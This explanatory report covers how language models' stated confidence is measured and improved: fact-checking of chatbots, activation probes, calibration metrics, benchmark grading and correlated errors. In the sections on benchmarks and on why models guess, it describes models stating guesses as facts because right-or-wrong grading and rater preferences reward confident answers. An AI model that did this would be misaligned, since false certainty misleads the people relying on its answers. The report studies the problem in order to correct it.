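Ten answers sampled within a minute show only part of the variation that users see. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes ten weeks in which its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. They annotated the answers to 22 questions by hand and compared them with their own benchmark answers. These questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The five criteria for assessing the answers were factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

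*Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news account of the benchmark by TRT Haber, reports that the test began in mid-July and covered Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when England won the women's European Championship. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

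A language model can produce a plausible but wrong figure from official data. TRT Haber reports that when Full Fact asked Gemini on 4 August how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, it answered 12,210. The fact-checkers worked out that Gemini had taken the official total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction was right, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August.

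Many answers were accurate, and Full Fact found that no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. The recurring faults were outdated figures, missing sources, and rules for one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied to all of it. The charity's chief executive, Chris Morris, told reporters that the chatbots answered in the same confident tone whether they were right or out of date.

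A chatbot's answer can change from day to day for reasons other than the random sampling of tokens. The chatbot may find different web pages, or the company may have replaced the model. The world may also have changed, so that both answers were right at the time. Repeated sampling on one afternoon would probably miss an outdated benefit rate if every run found the same old page. For claims that change over time, an operator can repeat the question on later days and should store the source's date with the claim.

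### Probes

A probe is a small formula that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is right. Building one takes four steps.

1. Collect questions with known answers, put each to the model several times and record how often it is right.
2. Record the activations at one layer of the model, for example at the last token of the question.
3. Fit one weight for each activation so that the weighted sum predicts the model's accuracy.
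4. For a new question, record the same activations and apply the weights.

Miao and Ungar built a probe like this for Qwen2.5-7B. They estimated the model's accuracy on each question from 50 answers, and the probe predicted that accuracy from activations recorded before the model began to answer. On questions it had not seen, the probe accounted for 55% of the variation in accuracy. The activations contained this information even though nobody had asked the model how confident it was.

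Cacioli fitted six probes to Gemma 3 4B, at three layers and two token positions. Their AUROC ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, and the best one used a middle layer at the last token of the answer. The model's stated confidence had a lower AUROC, 0.554.

Once the probe's weights have been trained, computing a score takes almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internal activations. The weights are also specific to one model, so a new version needs new ones. A probe that uses only activations from the question gives every answer to that question the same score. Using activations from the end of the answer allows the scores to differ.

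The labelled questions also have to resemble the text being tested. A probe trained on trivia may work poorly on claims about bridge engineering. Miao and Ungar note that long, open-ended text would need a different training target.

### The gap between internal signal and stated confidence

A model could in principle use the information about accuracy in its activations when it states its confidence, but it often doesn't. Miao and Ungar investigated why. The weights of a probe define a direction in the space of activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, they compared the direction that predicted the model's accuracy with the one that predicted the confidence it stated when asked only for a number. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

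Accuracy and stated confidence therefore have nearly separate directions inside the model. This is limited evidence, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Accuracy and stated confidence could still be related, since activations along the two directions can rise and fall together. Computing each direction instead as the difference between the average activations for high and low values raised the similarity to 0.26.

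When the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in one response, that second measure of similarity fell sharply, to −0.63 at one layer. The activations that went with high stated confidence therefore pointed partly away from those that went with correct answers. This may be a reason to ask for confidence in a separate call, though large commercial models may not have the same problem, since DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 gave useful confidence ratings together with their answers.

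Miao and Ungar then made the model's stated confidence follow its internal confidence. They asked the same questions under 11 prompts, from very cautious to very confident, and subtracted the average activations behind low confidence from those behind high confidence. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations, a technique called steering, raises or lowers the stated confidence. On the maths problems, Mistral-7B's mean stated confidence was 65% without steering. Strong steering lowered it to 23% or raised it to 99%, depending on the direction.

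For each new question, a probe estimated the model's accuracy, and the software chose the amount of steering that would, on average, produce a stated confidence equal to that estimate. The table gives the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

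The gap shrank by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6. The practical gain for an operator is unclear, because anyone who can steer the model this way already has the probe's estimate and can write it directly into the dependency record. The main comparison leaves out the probe's own estimate, so it doesn't show what steering adds. Steering would help when the model's own text has to give readers a confidence level, although the method averages 50 stated numbers for each question.

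Other work suggests that a model's numerical confidence ratings are harder to correct than its wording. Mazzaccara and colleagues looked for internal features, or patterns of activation, that make Qwen3-4B write "might" instead of "is". They found a small set of features for uncertainty, while certainty appeared to be the model's default. Amplifying 20 of the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 overconfidently worded answers. Tripling the same features produced "I don't know" in 30 of 82 cases where the model had wrongly committed to an answer, but lowered only one of 241 overconfident ratings below 5.

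Cacioli tried to close the gap through training, by teaching Gemma 3 4B to state in one response what ten samples reveal, and registered the plan and its stopping rules in advance. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. For each question, the number of correct answers set the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. This target is stricter than agreement among the samples because it requires an answer key, so the AUROC of 0.999 reported for the ten samples doesn't show how well agreement works on claims whose truth is unknown.

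The registered experiment failed. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points, a result that required stopping under the registered plan. To avoid training the model on wrong answers, the training set included only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct. Nearly all the remaining examples therefore had high confidence, so the model had little chance to learn when to state low confidence.

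Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the plan. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions, compared with 0.501 for a control model trained on shuffled confidence values. But the model now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 77% of the answers it marked 95% and 22% of those it marked 5%. On multiple-choice questions from other subjects, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The trivia result needs repeating because it comes from one small model and from a change made after the first attempt had failed.

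This training also lowered the model's accuracy on trivia from 57% to 50%. Yang and colleagues had the same problem when they trained models to decide whether they could solve a question. Models fine-tuned on the decisions alone kept an average of 34% of their original performance in maths. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct decisions, preserved all of it. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B scored 0.80 before writing any answer, slightly above the 0.78 for agreement among five answers. Anyone who trains a model to assess itself should retest its ordinary answers afterwards.

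### Matching the method to the situation

The evidence favours starting with a score that takes little compute and generating repeated answers only where an error would have serious consequences. For a closed model, that score is stated confidence, which did well on two commercial models. For an open model, it is the minimum token probability, especially if the model is small and its answers nearly always express certainty.

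When an error would have serious consequences, it is better to treat a low score on either measure as a reason to check the claim than to average the two scores, since a high score can hide a low one. An error that the model makes consistently may score high on both, so an operator still needs to check high-stakes claims against a source, but can use the scores to decide which to check first.

The table below is based on this reasoning. "Sampling" means generating ten answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. The last column leaves out the 18 to 90 judgements needed for the grouping.

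| Model | Text | Cost of an error | Method | Extra calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | short answer | low | confidence stated with the answer | 0 |
| closed | short answer | high | stated confidence and sampling | 10 |
| closed | long text | low | a number beside each claim | 0 |
| closed | long text | high | P(True) for each claim, and sampling on a question made from it | 12 |
| open | short answer | low | minimum token probability | 0 |
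| open | short answer | high | a probe fitted on similar questions, and sampling | 10 |
| open | long text | low | minimum probability among the words that carry the claim | 0 |
| open | long text | high | the same minimum, and sampling on a question made from the claim | 11 |

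## Measuring and improving calibration

To find out whether nine in ten claims given a confidence of 0.9 are true, an operator needs a labelled test set, which is a sample of claims that people have checked and marked true or false.

### Building the test set

1. Draw claims from the text the system really produces, with the splitter and confidence prompt it normally uses.
2. Have people check each claim against sources without seeing its confidence, because a high number could sway them.
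3. Store the verdict beside the confidence.
4. Set half of the claims aside. A correction fitted on one half needs testing on the other.

When errors are rare, a random sample contains few of them. In the worked batch, where 4% of claims are false, 400 random claims would include about 16 false ones. Sampling the doubtful claims more heavily helps find more errors. If 9,000 of the 10,000 claims have a confidence of at least 0.95, and the operator checks 200 of those and 200 of the other 1,000, each checked claim represents 45 claims in the confident group or five in the doubtful group. Any average over the whole batch has to weight the checked claims by those numbers.

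Confidence also has to be scored against a label that matches what it estimates. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before the model starts reasoning, which estimates its chance of solving the problem, from confidence stated afterwards, which estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. The first should be compared with how often repeated attempts succeed, and the second with whether the finished answer is correct.

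### Reliability tables and three measures

A reliability table groups claims by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its claims that are true. The table below does this for 100 hypothetical claims, 80 of them true, using three ways of assigning confidence.

| Confidence assigned | Group | Claims | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% throughout | 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 10 points |
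| 80% throughout | 80% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 0 |
| two levels | 95% | 60 | 57 | 95% | 0 |
| two levels | 57.5% | 40 | 23 | 57.5% | 0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces such a table to one number. It is the average gap, ignoring its sign and weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |share true − average confidence|

The Brier score needs no groups. For each claim, take the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and average the squared differences:

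Brier score = average of (c − y)²

Lower is better for both. AUROC, which measures discrimination, needs only a rule for ties, which count as half.

| Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% throughout | 0.10 | 0.170 | 0.50 |
| 80% throughout | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| two levels | 0 | 0.126 | 0.78 |

If a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 claims and 80 are true, each true claim adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the total squared error and each false one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 17.0, and the average, called the Brier score, is 0.170. Stating 80% for every claim would lower the score to 0.160. The difference of 0.010 is the square of the 10-point gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and it is the part of the score due to poor calibration.

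The drop in Brier score from 0.160 to 0.126 comes entirely from better discrimination, since ECE is zero in both cases. The two-level scores separate a group of claims that are nearly all true from the rest. An editor with time to check 40 claims would find 17 of the 20 false ones in the lower group, compared with about eight in a random 40.

A Brier score means little without the error rate of the test set. In the worked batch, a constant confidence of 96% scores 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.038, which looks far better than 0.126 only because false claims are rarer in that batch. A fair comparison is with the score of a constant confidence on the same claims.

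ECE depends on how claims are grouped, because opposite errors within a group cancel. For example, if a system assigns 90% confidence to 50 claims and 70% to another 50, and 40 claims in each set are true, ECE is 0.10 when the sets are grouped separately but zero when they are combined. Small groups can also make a well-calibrated system look miscalibrated. If a system assigns 80% confidence to ten claims that each have an 80% chance of being true, the gap between its confidence and the percentage that are true will still average about 10 points by chance. With 250 claims, the gap averages about two points.

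AUROC is the more useful measure when an editor uses the scores to decide what to check next, while a reliability table is more useful when the scores themselves will be shown to readers or used to set a threshold.

### ConfidenceBench

Recent commercial models differ widely on these measures. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions, counting GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort as three models. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100% that it was right.

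The questions fell into four groups of 50. Some asked the model to picture a physical scene, such as a marble in an upturned mug with a hole in it. Others asked for exact arithmetic or a specific word from a well-known book. The last group asked for facts that were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

Someone who picks one of four options at random and states 25% confidence each time has an average Brier score of 0.1875. The last column below gives a stricter baseline, calculated here from the published accuracies. It is the Brier score a model would get if its confidence on every question equaled its overall accuracy.

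| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

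Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model but not the best calibrated. Five other models had a lower ECE, although most of those gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 had the same Brier score to three decimals, with Gemini's higher accuracy offset by Claude's greater tendency to give low confidence to its wrong answers.

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser. One was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 69% of the questions correctly but whose stated confidence was no more useful than giving the same number for every answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, did worst. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence near 25% or above 80%, and those above 80% were often wrong. A new version of a model therefore needs its own test, regardless of how the old version scored.

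ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report average confidence minus accuracy. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable questions, strong models reported 25% confidence but picked the right option far more often than that, perhaps because the options contained unintended clues.

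The benchmark's human baseline comes from only one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Its 200 multiple-choice questions are all in English, and nobody outside the team can inspect them. Results on these questions are weak evidence of how a model handles claims in a long article.

### Why models guess

Many models state guesses as facts, and one explanation is how developers grade them. On a typical benchmark, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

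Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of factual errors to the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text. They prove a lower bound on the error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" in such cases, but tests that grade answers only as right or wrong reward guessing instead.

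Their repair is to print a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions of existing benchmarks. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 an error costs one point, and at t = 0.9 it costs nine. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

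We can see the effect by treating the 100 claims with two levels of confidence as answers to test questions, and comparing a model that gives all 100 with one that gives only the 60 it is 95% sure of.

| Grading | Gives all 100 answers | Gives only the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| right or wrong | 80 | 57 |
| t = 0.5, errors cost 1 | 60 | 54 |
| t = 0.9, errors cost 9 | −100 | 30 |

Answering everything still scores higher than withholding the doubtful answers at t = 0.5, as it should, because those answers are right 57.5% of the time. At t = 0.9, answering everything scores much lower than withholding them.

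The harm from a wrong answer differs between a pub quiz and a hospital, so any confidence threshold can seem arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues accept this but argue that stating the threshold makes grading fair, even if someone picks it at random. A single model can then be best at every threshold by answering whenever its confidence exceeds the stated one. They call this behavioural calibration, and an evaluator can test for it by comparing error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence.

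A model with search tools can look up a birthday instead of guessing it, but when the search finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess.

A harder objection is that human raters, as well as benchmarks, reward confident answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the raters whose preferences steer later training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so models learn to sound sure. New benchmark rules would not remove that pressure, so Kalai and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they write that the problem can only be solved by changing how existing benchmarks score answers.

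They also don't test whether new grading would change how developers train models, but there is evidence that a similar reward changes how a single model behaves. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a warning marker while reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it, so the marker raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below 57%. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that carried a warning rose from 38% to 59%, and accuracy rose from 18% to 29%.

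An operator can apply the same rule to a pipeline, even though they can't change how benchmarks are graded. If publishing a false claim does nine times as much harm as publishing a true one does good, the system should leave out claims with a calibrated confidence below 0.9.

### Rescaling on labelled claims

The easiest way to improve calibration is to correct the model's stated confidence levels without changing the model. If claims marked 90% turn out to be true 80% of the time, software can replace 90% with 80%.

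When the confidences take many different values, a smooth formula works better than a lookup table. A common one, Platt scaling, converts the confidence c into log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), multiplies by a number a, adds a number b and converts the result back to a confidence. The operator chooses the a and b that best fit half of the labelled claims, then tests them on the other half. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, for example, 95% becomes 81% and 99% becomes 91%.

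This rescaling can't improve discrimination. As long as *a* is positive, the claims stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. In the example of 100 claims, rescaling can change every 90% to 80% and improve the Brier score by 0.010, but it can't separate the claims into the two levels. A model that marks nearly every answer 95% needs a method that can better distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

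More elaborate corrections use the text as well as the number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a second language model to read each question and answer and predict whether the answer was right. On new questions of the same kind, ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.07. This method requires the operator to run two large models instead of one.

Lighter methods can make calibration worse. Liu and Wang tested LitCab, which adjusts a model's token probabilities with a small added layer, on answers to everyday requests. AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.575, but ECE got worse, from 0.162 to 0.212.

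### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also train the model itself to state more accurate confidence levels. In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, the reward y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtracted the Brier penalty, making the reward y − (q − y)².

Honesty maximises this reward. Let p be the true chance that the answer is right:

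expected reward = p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]
= 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the best number to state is the true probability. The remaining term, p², increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A scoring rule is called proper if reporting honest probabilities gives the best expected score, but not every proper rule works here. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Adding a point for correctness removes that incentive, but not if the penalty is logarithmic. An honest answer at 50% confidence then has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence gets 0.

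Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer. The table gives results on new questions of this type and averages over six other test sets, which range from trivia to graduate-level science.

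| Training | Accuracy, same type | ECE, same type | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| the same, with a second model judging | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty lowered accuracy on the training task by about one point and cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03. Training that rewarded only correct answers left the model worse calibrated on the other tests than it was without training, as expected from the incentive argument. Discrimination improved less than calibration. On the training task, AUROC was 0.69 with the penalty and 0.50, no better than chance, without it.

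Prompting can't replace a training reward that penalizes poor calibration. When Damani and colleagues told the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip that reasoning.

Guo and colleagues used an equivalent reward in a separate experiment and got a similar result. Training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy stayed about the same, at 36%. A constant confidence of 36% would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the model had learned more than its average accuracy. The share of its errors that came with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%. A more recent method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

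### Training on single claims

These methods give each answer one confidence value, but an article with 20 claims needs 20 values. Liu and Wang found that simply adding up the Brier rewards of all the claims works badly. About 95% of the model's confidence values ended up above 0.9. As training made more of the claims true, the model could easily earn reward by giving every claim high confidence. The algorithm also compared whole answers, which differed mainly in which claims they contained, so the quality of the confidence values hardly affected the outcome.

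Their method, CURE, therefore trains accuracy and confidence separately.

1. The model learns to reason, list its claims and give each a confidence. The training examples come from its own answers, after a checker has compared the claims with search results and another language model has corrected the confidence values. Reinforcement learning then penalises claims that are irrelevant, impossible to check or inconsistent with the reasoning.
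2. The model sees pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidence values, and learns to prefer the version whose values fit the evidence.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards true claims. Each claim earns 1 if the evidence supports it, minus a fixed cost of 0.6. The software leaves the words and numbers that express confidence out of this step, so that it doesn't undo the second one.

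If a scoring rule deducts 0.6 points for every claim, a true claim gains a net 0.4 and a false one loses 0.6, so a claim is worth making only if its chance of being true exceeds 60%. The ratio of gain to loss is the same as in the rule of Kalai and colleagues at t = 0.6.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, are mixed. In the table, the untrained model's confidence comes from its token probabilities.

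| Test | Measure | Untrained | CURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyday requests (FactBench) | ECE | 0.162 | 0.136 |
| everyday requests (FactBench) | AUROC | 0.541 | 0.667 |
| biographies | share of claims supported | 45.7% | 65.9% |
| biographies | ECE | 0.124 | 0.189 |
| biographies | AUROC | 0.691 | 0.676 |

After training, the model made far fewer false claims in biographies, but its confidence became slightly worse at identifying those that remained. Liu and Wang attribute the untrained model's better ECE to its uniformly low confidence, which happened to match its low accuracy. They also report relative improvements over other trained systems of 39.9% in accuracy (from 47.1% to 65.9%) and 16.0% in AUROC (from 0.575 to 0.667).

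An AUROC of 0.667 means that a true claim scores higher than a false one two times out of three. Such scores can help an editor decide which claims to check first, but they are a weak basis for publishing claims unchecked. The main benefit of CURE for an operator may be that the text contains fewer errors before anyone checks it.

### Confidence values that bunch before training

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that a model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per maths problem from three open models. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of the answers, and their stated confidence clustered at high values even for wrong answers.

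Training has trouble moving a model away from such a starting point because it changes the likelihood of each confidence value in proportion to how often the model already produces that value. If a model says 95% in 99 cases out of 100 and 30% in the other, a question that deserves 30% produces only a weak training signal. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier reward, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two maths tests, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

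They fixed this by widening the range of confidence values before reinforcement learning began. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and scored each one 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Each answer's confidence target was the average of its own score and the share of the 50 that were right. If 20 of the 50 are right, a right answer gets 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.2. They then drew equal numbers of examples for each target value, because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. The model learned confidence from all of these examples but learned reasoning only from the right answers. Cacioli's registered experiment did not balance its examples across target values.

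The extra stage helped all five reinforcement-learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried. Added to Damani and colleagues' Brier reward, it cut ECE on maths from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863 and accuracy from 65.3% to 67.2%. The stage did much less on its own. On subjects other than maths, it halved the untrained model's ECE but lowered its AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612.

### New subjects and long conversations

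Calibration learned on one subject only partly carries over to others. The model trained by Damani and colleagues had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 on its training task and 0.21 on the other tests. The separate judging model had an ECE of 0.07 on the training task and 0.24 on the other tests. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), a model trained with a Brier reward on trivia and search questions had an ECE of 0.157 on those questions and 0.333 on school maths problems. With the extra stage used by Wang and colleagues, ECE was 0.086 on maths but still 0.182 elsewhere.

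An average gap of 20 points would make the confidence values useless for telling whether 4% or 10% of the claims in the worked batch are false. An operator whose system switches from writing about bridges to writing about medicine needs a new labelled set, and should treat the old confidence values as a rough ranking until that set is ready.

Overconfidence can sometimes be detected without labeled answers. If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidence values for different answers should not add up to more than 100%. A model that gives 1931 a confidence of 80% in one run and 1937 a confidence of 70% in another is overconfident about at least one of them. Damani and colleagues found that these sums stayed close to 100% on the task their model was trained on but exceeded 100% on new tasks.

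Calibration can also worsen during a conversation. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B factual questions and then tried to persuade it to change its answers. With confidence measured by token probabilities, ECE had risen by about 0.20, 0.14 and 0.10 on three sets of questions after the second reply. With confidence stated by the model, ECE on trivia rose from 0.22 to 0.42. Many more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In 24% of the conversations where confidence rose, the answer had changed from right to wrong.

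The effect was weaker for Gemma 2 9B, whose stated confidence had an ECE about 0.05 higher on two of the sets and slightly lower on the third. All the models tested are small and date from 2024, so the size of the effect in current commercial models is uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem with a small network that reads the model's activations. They trained it to match the share of right answers at each turn of the conversation, and it kept Llama's ECE after the second reply between 0.02 and 0.06. Operators of closed models can't use this fix, but if an editor or a second model has challenged a draft, the operators can ask for the model's confidence in the revised claim in a fresh call that leaves out the argument. The labelled test set should then include claims revised this way, because figures from first drafts may not apply to them.

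## Why consistent errors go undetected

A well-calibrated system can still make the same mistakes on every run. Most checks that take little compute detect disagreement between repeated answers, between models or between one sentence and the next, and a consistent error produces no such disagreement.

### One model repeats its mistake

In an agreement check, an operator asks the model that wrote a claim the same question several times and flags the claim if the answers differ. Suppose the operator runs this check on the worked batch. It flags 192 of the 240 errors that vary between runs and none of the 160 stable errors. It also flags 480 true claims, because a model sometimes gives different answers to a question it usually gets right.

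| | In the batch | Flagged | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 9,600 | 480 | 9,120 |
| Errors that vary | 240 | 192 | 48 |
| Stable errors | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| All claims | 10,000 | 672 | 9,328 |
| Share false | 4.0% | 28.6% | 2.2% |

Removing the flagged claims lowers the error rate from 4% to 2.2%. But stable errors now make up 77% of the false claims, up from 40%, so a second round of the same check would find little. Even if the check caught every varying error and still flagged 480 true claims, the 160 stable errors would remain among 9,280 claims, an error rate of 1.7%.

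The 40% share of stable errors is invented. In the small test by Meyer and colleagues, six of 17 errors (35%) were stable, but 17 errors are too few to estimate the share reliably. Also, an error that recurs in all of three repeats might not recur in all of ten.

Models can be confidently wrong even about facts they know. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, measured how often this happens.

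1. They asked models trivia questions six times each and kept the questions that a model answered correctly every time.
2. They asked those questions again after an ordinary-looking introduction, such as a request for help or an instruction to be accurate.
3. They collected the wrong answers and measured the model's certainty in each, using token probabilities or semantic entropy.
4. They counted the wrong answers above a threshold, which they had set to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as possible.

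Across four types of introduction, the models gave wrong answers to 4% to 14% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked plainly, but named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. In the tests that measured certainty, the model's certainty was above the threshold for 9% to 43% of the errors, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

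These percentages leave out questions that a model consistently gets wrong, including any where it has learned a falsehood, so they don't show what share of all errors is stable. The threshold can also be fairly low. In one example from an earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), it was a token probability of only 0.5, and about 20% of Mistral 7B's errors exceeded it. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

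Both papers tested only small open models from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current commercial systems. Size alone did not remove the problem. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version.

Confident errors also recur more than other errors when the introduction changes. Simhi and colleagues listed the questions that produced confident errors under different introductions and calculated the overlap, meaning the share of questions on either list that appeared on both. For Mistral, with certainty measured by token probability, the overlap was 41%, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. If the two lists are equally long, about 58% of the confident errors on one are also on the other, and the rest disappear under the other introduction. Varying the wording of a question may therefore expose some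 errors that identical repeats miss.

Raising the temperature is less useful. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, sampled 25 answers to each question at temperatures of 0.7 and 1. The most common answer differed between the two settings in only 2.9% of cases.

Asking the model to reconsider its answer doesn't solve the problem either. When Simhi and colleagues compared ways of catching errors, methods based on the model's uncertainty did well overall but much worse on confident errors. Prompts, including one that asked the model to reflect on its answer, did worst on those errors. Probes, which read the model's activations, did better.

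A second model may catch consistent errors. On questions that two models both had the knowledge to answer, the overlap between their errors was only 9% to 16%. However, models can also share gaps in knowledge, and the test excluded questions that would expose those gaps.

### Different models make the same mistake

A shared error occurs when different models give the same wrong answer to a question. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how common shared errors are in answers from over 350 models. Their largest dataset came from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Another came from Stanford University's Helm leaderboard and covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

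On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have matched a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random picks.

Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, though. People who write multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong options, so even models with nothing in common would often choose the same one. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both give the right answer would then count as sharing an error.

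The differences between pairs of models are harder to explain away. On the Hugging Face questions, agreement on wrong answers was about seven percentage points higher for models from the same company and eight points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. On Helm, agreement was about five points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, but only two points higher when the models came from the same company. A strong model from another company may therefore be less independent than an operator expects.

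Models from different companies can also make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. An operator can compare two models' wrong answers on a labelled test set before using one to check the other.

Models can also share errors of judgement. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. The human ratings are subjective, so some of this correlation may reflect the human raters' tastes.

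### Two studies of voting

If models often share errors, a vote among them may only repeat the mistake. Two papers from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about this.

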